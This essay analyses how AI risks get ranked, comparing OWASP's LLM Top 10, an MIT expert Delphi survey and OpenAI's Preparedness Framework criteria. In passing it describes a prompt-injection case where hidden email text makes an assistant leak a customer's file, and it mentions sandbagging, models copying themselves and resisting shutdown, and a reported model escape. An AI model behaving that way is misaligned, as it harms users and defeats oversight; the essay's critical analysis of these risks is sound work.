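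These claims can be reconciled. OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit what it can do afterward. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, gives the example of a fooled agent that can reach one record instead of a whole database. If many companies already work this way, attackers could fool models more and more often while causing few incidents worth recording. This defense effect would come from restricting applications rather than from better models.

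The vote and the incident record agree on sensitive information disclosure, even though companies presumably work hard to prevent leaks too, since leaks bring fines and angry customers. OWASP would therefore need to show that work against prompt injection keeps incidents out of databases in a way that work against leaks doesn't.

Misclassification may explain part of the difference. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide on a Taiwanese technology site, describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle, and the final damage at the center. Prompt injection is typically a way in, while a leak is damage. If hidden text in an email makes an assistant send out a customer's file, the customer sees a leak, and whoever reports it may never discover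 the email. Even with a full report, a classifier limited to one label per incident could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure.

Vulnerability databases may also be a poor fit for prompt injection, because they work best for a specific flaw in one product, which its maker can fix. In the 2024 article, Wilson said that a programmer can answer yes or no when asked whether a system is vulnerable to SQL injection, while for language models the question is how vulnerable the system is and in what ways. A weakness that every model shares to some degree may not get a separate entry for each application that contains it.

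Better evidence could separate the explanations:

- To test for strong defenses, researchers could compare similar applications with and without them. Many more successful attacks on the unprotected ones would support OWASP. Logs of blocked attempts would help too, as long as someone checked how many of the attempts were serious.
- Under-reporting would show up in confidential data from insurers, or from the firms that companies hire after a breach, if it contained far more cases than the public databases.
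- For misclassification, people could reread a random sample of the 6,639 incidents and mark every risk that played a part, instead of only one. They should also look at some of the 1,075 records that lacked detail, because attacks that are hard to trace may be common among them.
- Overestimated risk would be the likeliest explanation if poorly protected applications, watched closely for a year, attracted few serious attempts or came to little harm.

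Rereading the sample would take the least work of these, and OWASP already has the records. Until someone does such work, the low count is weak evidence either way. OWASP's case for first place is stronger if it leaves out the defense effect and relies on three reasons that don't depend on incident counts: no one knows how to separate instructions from data inside a model, the weakness exists wherever a model reads untrusted material, and a fooled model can now take real actions through an agent.

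Explaining away a low count is also risky. OWASP takes the low count for prompt injection as a sign of how hard people are fighting it, but a high count would have confirmed it as the top risk, so by that reasoning no count could have moved it down.

### Misinformation and the missing attacker

Misinformation had the opposite result. It ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, the widest gap between the two for any risk on the list. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking, and misinformation finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

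OWASP's explanation is that wrong answers can now do more than mislead users, because applications use a model's output to call tools, write code and approve actions. In the words of the 2026 document, quoted by Invicti, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical security flaw. An engineer might spend three hours looking for it, and the damage could be much worse if the assistant could also change live systems.

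Mend.io suggests that security experts underrate misinformation because they think first of attackers, and misinformation often has none. Eric's guide contains a small, informal example. Before opening the list, Eric wrote down the three most important risks that came to mind: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much. Misinformation wasn't among them. Eric's explanation was that these three risks all arise as a single request moves through a system, where permissions and checks can stop them, while misinformation does its damage when a person or another program relies on the answer.

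The incident record is also biased toward failures that are easy to notice and report. A chatbot's false statement makes a good news story, and people can report it without knowing how the model works. Adding a database of AI harms to the vulnerability databases probably brought in many such cases, and a different mix of databases could have changed misinformation's rank. Counting incidents also gives a silly answer the same weight as a ruined business. The record doesn't support Mend.io's inference that the most expensive failures are those without an attacker, because a high number of incidents doesn't establish what they cost.

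Where the vote and the incident record disagreed, OWASP concluded that the record was too low for prompt injection and that the vote was too low for misinformation. Either conclusion may be right, but both make a risk look more serious, and a method that corrects estimates only upward can't identify a risk that people worry about too much. To find one, the project would have to question high votes that have low incident records as closely as it questioned the low vote for misinformation.

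### What incident records leave out

Some harms never reach a database. A company may fix a leak quietly or never discover it. New laws may help a little. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. But Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems...* that the act governs products, not how a customer sets up an agent. If a customer gives a sound product far too many permissions, which is the kind of failure "excessive agency" describes, the resulting accident may fall outside the rule.

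Slow harms are difficult to record because they have no specific date. People in an office may gradually lose the ability to check a model's work without anything going wrong on a particular day. A database might record the eventual mistake as misinformation and leave out the years of declining skill that led to it.

Incident records contain only harms that have already happened, so a ranking based on them could not have included an AI-assisted pandemic, however likely one was. For rare and enormous harms, we would expect an empty record whether the yearly risk were one in a thousand or one in a million.

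The AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories and other published reports, so it misses events that no one wrote about. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort that database's incidents by the repository's domains and to rate how much harm each one did. The ratings improve on a plain count because a serious case no longer weighs the same as a trivial one. But the tracker misses the same events because it starts from the same reports.

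New kinds of failure are also easy to overlook, because people have to file them under existing headings. In 2026 OWASP put attacks through images and audio under prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that adding small new categories would have fragmented the list without any benefit. This keeps the list short but can hide a growing danger. For example, insecure AI-written code could become far more common in a year when improper output handling drops to last place.

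### The model as a component and as an actor

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It treats a model as an actor that uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems, whereas the 2026 language-model list treats a model as a component inside an application. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) describes this as a division between the model layer and the execution layer.

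A model that summarizes customers' emails for a clerk is a component, but it becomes an actor if the company lets it issue refunds, remember earlier customers and change their accounts. Mend.io recommends asking of every AI system whether it can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. A company that asks these questions may find that a system it considers a chatbot belongs on the agentic list.

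The two lists overlap. Excessive agency concerns what a model can do with tools and permissions, yet it ranks third on the list for components. OWASP refers readers from that entry to the agentic list, and Respan notes that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two. Where OWASP draws that boundary therefore affects the ranking. If it moved excessive agency entirely to the agentic list, supply chain would return to third place even if no application had become more dangerous.

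Prompt injection is also relevant to both lists. It ranks first on one, and attackers can use it to hijack an agent's goals, which is the first entry on the agentic list. One attack could therefore be evidence for both top entries, and adding up incidents across the two lists would count it twice.

### Who votes and who pays

OWASP attributes the 2026 edition to hundreds of AI security experts. OWASP (2026) also announced in September that the project had passed 30,000 members, but that is the size of its LinkedIn group, not the number of people who voted. Anyone can contribute to the project, unlike the expert panels that estimate the probability and severity of AI risks. People who volunteer for a security project probably know a lot about attacks. They may also think about attacks more than most people do, which would help explain the low vote for misinformation.

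Many of them also have commercial interests. The September announcement welcomed four new sponsors (F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo) and printed praise for the list from companies that sell AI security. One of them was Zenity, which secures AI agents and whose co-founder Michael Bargury said that the rise of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". Wilson, who led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. SC Media produced its article on the new list in partnership with the project.

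A shared point of view among people who sell defenses is a more plausible problem than a sponsor buying a place for a risk, which none of this shows. These sellers often see attacks that others miss, but their votes may also reflect what they can sell. A filter for prompt injection or a permissions system for agents is easier to turn into a product than a fix for ordinary wrong answers. OWASP could check whether this affects the ranking by publishing separate results for people who sell security products, people who buy them and people who do neither. If all three groups put prompt injection first and misinformation near the bottom, commercial interest would be an unlikely explanation for either result.

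## Ranking by expert estimates of probability and severity

Experts can estimate the chance of a harm that has never happened, so a ranking based on their judgment can include the rare and enormous harms that incident records miss. The survey by Saeri and colleagues ranked risks this way and put dangerous capabilities first. But the same answers can be ranked in several ways, and four of the 24 risks come first or tie for first in at least one ranking.

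### How the experts scored the risks

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group, and repeated rounds help separate real disagreements from misunderstandings of the question. The experts first answered in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the comments explaining them. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

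For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

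The scale covered ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told the experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds. Three of the ten look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No violations or minor ones |
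| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

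In the financial column, a loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between severe and catastrophic. In an early draft, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion. Six people who tested the draft thought this was too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but didn't raise the ceiling for severe losses. They decided that adding a sixth level would make the survey too demanding. One expert asked in a comment which level to choose for a loss in the gap.

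*A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a presentation to NIST by Thompson, one of the study's main authors, shows a scale without the gap. On that scale, severe losses extend to $100 billion, and ambiguous cases are rounded down, according to a note. The experts used the version with the gap, so two who expected the same $50 billion loss could have assigned their points to different levels.

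### Five rankings from one survey

The published top five comes from mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, explains the calculation with an example. Suppose the experts give a risk a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Multiplying each probability by the number of its level gives:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

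The table compares this ranking with four others. It includes the five risks with the highest mean severity and two more that rank high under other rules.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Drop, in percentage points | Experts naming it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 21.6% |
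| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | Outside top five |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | Outside top five |
| Environmental harm | Outside top five | 17% | 12% | 5 | Outside top five |
| AI misalignment | Outside top five | About 17% | 9% | 8 | Outside top five |

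Most of these figures come from Saeri and colleagues. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information after mitigation come from PPC Land, a marketing news site that read them off the study's charts. These two figures may be less reliable, because the site misread another chart and named fraud as the experts' top concern.

Dangerous capabilities tie for first place by mean severity and rank first by chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, they tie on chance of catastrophe with weapons and cyberattacks and with environmental harm, although environmental harm is not in the top five by mean severity. When experts name their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks rank first, power centralization second, and disinformation and influence third, at 22.1%.

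Competitive dynamics, the race between companies or countries to release AI systems, changes rank the most. It ties for first by mean severity but is sixth at best by the chance of catastrophe, and it has one of the lower chances once mitigations are in place. Mitigations cut that chance from 16.6% to 7%, which ties for the largest drop in percentage points and is the largest proportional drop in the table.

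False information ranks fifth by mean severity but eighth at best by the chance of catastrophe, behind the six other risks in the table and governance failure (about 14%). Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) wrongly reported that the five risks with the highest mean severity "stood out with higher probabilities" of catastrophe. Environmental harm and misalignment both rank ahead of false information by the chance of catastrophe.

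The study's own researchers have presented the top of the list in different ways. The paper's table starts with dangerous capabilities, while Thompson starts with weapons and cyberattacks. The paper's executive summary names four risks as the most severe but leaves out competitive dynamics, which ties for first. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* lets readers change the order, and the severity chart initially sorts risks by their chance of catastrophe. All of these are fair summaries of a three-way tie, but a reader who saw only one could easily misunderstand which risks the experts put first.

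The three tied risks may also describe some of the same disasters. Suppose a company racing its competitors releases a model too early, the model can design weapons, and a terrorist uses it to build one. An expert could count the deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap between the last two. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes their co-author Peter Slattery calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Because the ranking lists a cause beside its effects, it is hard to tell whether the panel was worried about three separate dangers or three stages of the same one.

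The drops are also hard to interpret. Experts may have thought some risks respond well to mitigation, or that work on them had already begun. A risk that starts at 21% also has more room to fall than one that starts at 12%. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations. They didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so a large drop is at most weak evidence that a risk is tractable.

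### How much of the order is real

The top five mean scores lie within 0.05 of each other. False information would have tied for first if the experts who rated it had, on average, moved five of their 100 points up one level. A difference that small isn't a good reason for a government to fund one program over another.

The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but they are uncertain. Saeri and colleagues give each average estimate a 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how much it might change with a different sample of similar experts.

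| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

All five intervals include the range from 16.9% to 18.1%, so a true average of 17.5% would be compatible with any of them. That doesn't make the five risks equal, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is probably real. A rough check is to combine half the width of each interval. For dangerous capabilities and false information:

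√(4.75² + 4.6²) ≈ 6.6

The two averages differ by 8.7 points, which is more than 6.6, so similar panels would probably also rate dangerous capabilities as more likely to cause a catastrophe than false information. The same check shows no clear difference between dangerous capabilities and any of the other three risks. The check is only approximate because it treats the experts who rated each risk as separate groups, although some people rated several risks. The results suggest that the survey found four leading risks in no clear order, with false information behind them.

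An average can also hide disagreement. If four experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and a fifth puts it at 85%, the average is 21%, which none of them believes. The panel disagreed most about catastrophes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. So the 21.5% average for dangerous capabilities doesn't mean that a typical expert put the chance of catastrophe at about one in five, or that one in five experts predicted a catastrophe.

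### Averaging and multiplying level numbers

Mean severity also has a problem that surveying more experts wouldn't fix. Each level on the financial scale usually represents a loss about a hundred times as large as the level below, but adds only one to the score. The two invented risks below show how this can affect a ranking, assuming that a typical substantial loss is $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $100 billion.

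| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | Severe harm for certain | 80% substantial, 20% catastrophic |
| Mean severity | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Expected damage | $1 billion | About $20 billion |

Risk A has the higher score, but Risk B's expected damage is twenty times as large.

With the same dollar values, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe contributes $21.5 billion to expected damage, while all less severe outcomes together can add at most about $0.8 billion. A ranking of the 24 risks by expected damage should therefore give far more weight to the chance of catastrophe than to mean severity, and it would drop false information from the top five.

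Ranking by mean severity has the advantage of keeping the least reliable estimates from deciding the whole order. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe has a flaw, because the top severity level has no upper limit. A disaster that killed 2 million people and one that killed everybody would both count as level five. If most catastrophes from misalignment would kill everybody and most from environmental harm would kill around 2 million people, the two risks would be far from equal, even though the estimated chance of catastrophe is about 17% for both.

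Multiplying level numbers can go wrong in a similar way. Many organizations use a risk matrix, a grid with levels of probability along one side and levels of severity along the other, and some multiply the two numbers to get a score. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox Jr. showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Suppose each level of probability covers 20 percentage points and each level of severity covers $20 million:

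| | Probability (level) | Damage (level) | Matrix score | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk C | 39% (2) | $39 million (2) | 4 | $15.2 million |
| Risk D | 41% (3) | $21 million (2) | 6 | $8.6 million |

Risk D ranks higher because its probability is just over a boundary, while Risk C is just under two. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than one in ten. Matrices do worst when frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large. Cox found that they can then be "worse than useless", giving worse results than choosing at random. AI risks often follow this pattern, ranging from frequent but small chatbot errors to rare but large pandemics.

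The Delphi study avoids part of the problem because its experts gave a probability for every level of harm, which provides much more information than one cell of a grid. But MIT FutureTech turns these answers back into something like a matrix by plotting mean severity against the chance of substantial harm or worse. It describes the risks in the upper right of the chart as "requiring immediate attention". Both axes come from the same 100 points, so risks that are high on one are usually high on the other. The second axis also treats a single death and a million deaths alike, since both are at least substantial harm.

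### Who answered, and about what

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so a different group rated each risk. The groups ranged from 34 experts for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 120 for dangerous capabilities and 68 for competitive dynamics. Comparing two risks therefore partly means comparing two groups of specialists. People may choose to study a danger because they already consider it serious, and if this is truer of weapons researchers than of privacy researchers, weapons would rank higher as a result.

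The question about top concerns doesn't have this problem, because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three. Their answers were more spread out, and only a little over a quarter of the panel chose the top risk. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns but only twentieth by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may have come to mind more easily, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale doesn't capture well.

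Another objection is that worried people may have been more willing to take part. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. To qualify, people needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Nine of those who named an employer worked at a frontier AI company, and 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America.

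Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned than experts in general and that its members have no record of accurate forecasting. They argue, however, that a generalist couldn't tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason to ask specialists how the risks differ, but a weaker reason to rely on their probabilities. If every specialist tended to exaggerate in the same way, their ranking could still be roughly right while all their percentages were too high.

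The levels of the severity scale don't match across kinds of harm. Election interference is on the same level as a loss of $10,000. At $10 million per death, the value used in the kitchen example, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold for catastrophe. Experts were to use the highest level that applied, so a risk could reach the top level through financial losses far smaller than the value of the deaths needed to reach it. The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent, and note that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They argue that any single scale for 24 risks involves such compromises, and suggest a separate Delphi study to improve the scale.

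The experts also seem to have disagreed about what counted as a catastrophe. Several comments convert a loss of $100 billion over five years into a threshold of $20 billion a year. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already did more damage than that, and another wrote the same about financial scams, so by this reading some catastrophes had already begun. But Axios described a catastrophe as "an event". Someone who pictured a single disaster might reasonably have given it a 1% chance, while someone who added up five years of fraud might have said 90%. If the panel included both kinds of reader, its average combines answers to two different questions.

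Another expert pointed out that the scale counts losses without subtracting gains. If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole became richer. Few people would put this harm to the engineers in the same class as a million deaths.

The study could settle some of this by asking experts which kind of harm they had in mind when they put points on the top level. Separate rankings for deaths, financial loss and political harm would be less tidy than a single list of 24 risks, but each ranking would have a much clearer meaning.

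The experts also had to imagine the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, because naming a budget might have tied answers to a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. One expert, commenting on power centralization, wrote that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust cases move slowly. That expert apparently left competition policy out of the scenario, yet Saeri and colleagues suggest it as a remedy for risks that stayed above 10%, including power centralization. If other experts made the same assumption, the 11% is an estimate of the risk without the most relevant remedy.

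AI welfare is the clearest example of a risk the scale couldn't measure. None of the ten kinds of harm covers harm to AI systems, and experts interpreted the question differently. The researchers left the risk out of their main charts and warn against reading its low score as a judgment that it is unimportant.

The experts were not asked to estimate marginal risk, meaning how much worse AI would make problems such as inequality and cybercrime, which would continue without it. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the study on an online forum, where a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. Grilo suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed.

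One expert raised the same problem with a medical example. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate a patient's kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, and people in those groups miss out on transplants and die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. Experts who compared the formula with different alternatives would have given different scores even if they agreed on all the facts.

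### Much lower numbers from forecasters

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. With mitigations, none of the 24 fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

Forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the probability of defined events, have produced much lower probabilities. Many of the forecasters have a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the highest of these estimates.

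Much of the gap must come from definitions. One tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi scale required 1 million deaths or any of several other harms, including the $100 billion loss. Far more events would meet the Delphi definition. But how much of the gap this explains is unknown, and previous research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. The panel could be too worried, or the forecasters could be too slow to take an unfamiliar danger seriously.

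Saeri and colleagues also say that their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is weak support, because the question's death threshold is one-thousandth of theirs and its financial threshold is twice theirs. Agreement within a factor of ten is also a loose standard for a ranking whose top five probabilities range from 12.8% to 21.5%.

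The researchers could easily test whether definitions explain the gap by putting the tournament's question to their own panel and asking successful forecasters to spread 100 points over the Delphi scale. If the two groups gave similar answers to the same question, definitions would explain most of the gap. If their answers still differed by a factor of 60, anyone using the survey would have to decide which group to believe.

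Whether expert estimates are calibrated matters less for the order of the risks than for how people use the percentages. The MIT AI Risk Repository states that most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action, and it cites American dam safety guidelines in support. But Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that their own figures summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that 10% is only a reference level for comparing risks. A regulator could still decide that a 10% estimate from experts justifies action, but it would not have the kind of evidence available for dams, where engineers can study the structure and the history of similar ones.

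The 18 figures above 10% also can't be combined into an overall forecast. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The researchers didn't ask experts for the chance of at least one, and they warn against inferring that it is high. The catastrophes are probably linked, as in the case of the terrorist with the rushed model, and one disaster could account for several entries.

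### Two years, five years or ten

The same experts can rank a risk low over one time horizon and high over another. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to rate the severity of 33 global risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

AI ranked 30th over two years partly because of how the Forum divides risks. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over the same period and cyber insecurity ranked sixth, and AI contributes to both. AI would presumably have ranked much higher if the Forum had counted AI-made propaganda and AI-assisted hacking as AI risks.

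The rise itself is to be expected if people think a danger is growing. Suppose one risk has a steady 4% chance of causing a disaster each year. Another starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point a year, reaching 10% in the tenth year.

| Period | Steady risk | Growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% | 3% |
| 5 years | 18% | 14% |
| 10 years | 34% | 43% |

The steady risk is ahead after two and five years, but the growing risk is ahead after ten. Someone buying insurance for next year should therefore care more about the steady risk, while a government planning a research program that will produce results in eight years should probably start with the growing one.

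Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon as a compromise. They thought that three years would tie the experts too closely to what AI could already do, and that ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful. Five years is reasonable for decisions that take effect by 2030, though it may favor harms already under way, such as fraud.

The date of a survey can also affect its ranking. The panel finished in November 2025, before Axios reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The experts might now rate misalignment or security weaknesses higher, or they might consider the incident a small one that developers can learn from. Saeri and colleagues recommend repeating the survey as AI develops. A second round with the same people and scale would show how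 quickly such a ranking goes out of date.

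## Testing for severity, novelty and permanence

Experts and forecasters give very different probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and AI companies mostly choose their top risks without publishing probabilities. Instead, they set criteria, and a risk that meets all of them gets special treatment, such as regular testing and safeguards that the company prepares in advance. The companies don't rank the risks that qualify.

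A risk must pass every entry test to make a company's list, so the company can leave out an enormous danger that fails a test unrelated to size. Under a scoring system, a high mark on one criterion can make up for a low mark on another, so an unlikely disaster can still rank high if it would be large enough.

### OpenAI's five tests

The most explicit tests are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. If a capability creates a risk that passes all five tests, it becomes a Tracked Category, meaning OpenAI checks for it before major releases and sets thresholds that trigger safeguards. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Capabilities that fail a test but might still contribute to severe harm can become Research Categories, which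 OpenAI studies without setting such thresholds.

The tests date from April 2025, and OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still assesses new models under the same three Tracked Categories.

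A risk is *plausible* if someone can identify "a causal pathway" from the most advanced AI to a severe harm. This excludes vague fears, such as AI somehow ending civilization by steps nobody can describe, but a plausible risk can still be unlikely. For example, OpenAI's biological evaluations cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each stage, about 1 attempt in 32 would succeed. With a 1 in 10 chance at each stage, 1 in 100,000 would. Both risks are plausible because each follows a causal pathway.

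To be *measurable*, a risk must depend on capabilities that OpenAI can test for, using evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This is the only criterion that concerns OpenAI's abilities rather than the danger itself. It helps explain why autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and resists shutdown, is a Research Category. OpenAI considers the threat models for this risk too immature for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories get.

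Sandbagging, another Research Category, could also make the tracked risks harder to measure. A model that sandbags deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging in the biological results for OpenAI's newest models. One of these models shows more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it is being tested.

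OpenAI counts a risk as *severe* only if the company has a plausible threat model in which thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Most everyday misuse falls short of this, and OpenAI gave the same reason for dropping persuasion from the framework. The company still works on smaller harms under other policies.

A *net new* outcome is one that nobody could have brought about with the tools of 2021, at least not "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". This excludes harms that AI doesn't change, such as a nerve agent made by a state that already has a chemical weapons program. But the qualifiers on scale, actor and cost make the test fairly easy to pass, because AI lowers the cost of almost anything a criminal does on a computer.

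Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning people either feel it immediately or have no feasible way to repair it. A hiring tool that slowly makes a company's decisions less fair would meet neither condition if an audit could find the problem and the company could compensate the applicants.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

Biological weapons pass all five tests. Nuclear weapons were also in a tracked category until April 2025, when OpenAI moved them to a Research Category. The company doesn't publish a result for each test, so the nuclear column below is partly inference.

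| Test | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A model coaches someone with basic training through making a known agent | A model supplies missing expertise, but the builder still needs fissile material |
| Measurable | Specialists have written evaluations for each stage | Much of the relevant knowledge is classified |
| Severe | A new agent could kill millions | A single bomb could kill many thousands |
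| Net new | Novices could not do this with the tools of 2021 | Only if AI opens the way to actors who could not build a bomb before |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Deaths are permanent, and nobody can recall a contagious agent | The blast is immediate |

Biological weapons might not pass the last test on speed alone, because an outbreak can take days or weeks to become obvious, and quarantine or vaccines may limit it. They pass more clearly because much of the harm is irremediable, especially with a new biological agent, against which OpenAI sees few safeguards in society.

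OpenAI puts chemical weapons in the same category as biological weapons, although it considers biological weapons potentially more severe and uses biological evaluations to judge both. It is less clear that chemical weapons would pass the tests on their own. As with the 24 risks in the expert survey, whether something counts as a top risk depends partly on what it is grouped with.

OpenAI says that building a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of classified expertise, along with fissile material and specialized equipment. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". So nuclear weapons apparently fail the measurability test, however many people they could kill.

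OpenAI also expects nuclear risks to be "of substantially greater severity". The comparison is probably with radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, rather than with biological weapons, because the remark follows a sentence about radiological weapons. OpenAI concludes that it should research nuclear risks first. Under a scoring system, greater severity would have been a reason to move them up the main list.

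The explanation combines two obstacles that should have different consequences. Secrecy limits what OpenAI can measure, so working more closely with the US government, as the company says it wants to, could put nuclear weapons back on the main list. The shortage of fissile material makes an attack less likely regardless of what OpenAI can measure. That is a good reason to worry less, but none of the five tests is about likelihood. If the shortage was OpenAI's real reason, nuclear weapons might stay off the list even if the company got all the access it needed.

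In practice the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse to help with weapons and checks that they do. But it has no defined level of nuclear capability at which extra safeguards become mandatory, so a model could become much more useful to a bomb-maker without triggering any.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal duties, puts nuclear weapons back under a main heading, together with chemical, biological and radiological risks. But it repeats the reasoning about classified information, and its two upper tiers of capability describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI keeps both documents in use, and OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. Although the headings differ, the company treats nuclear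 weapons in much the same way under both documents.

A Tracked Category is therefore best understood as a severe risk that OpenAI believes it knows how to test for. The categories are useful for predicting what the company will do next, but they are a poor guide to which dangers are largest.

### Similar tests, different lists

The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks like OpenAI's most useful for risks with four features:

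- heightened marginal risk compared with existing tools;
- severity and scale;
- credibility, meaning a believable path to extreme harm;
- velocity and irreversibility, meaning that the effects could be instantaneous or impossible to undo.

The Frontier Model Forum's tests are close to OpenAI's, except that none of them concerns measurement. That omission is enough to return nuclear weapons and dangerous autonomous behavior to the main risks. The Forum includes both among its shared domains, although it acknowledges that nobody has an established way to assess dangerous autonomous behavior.

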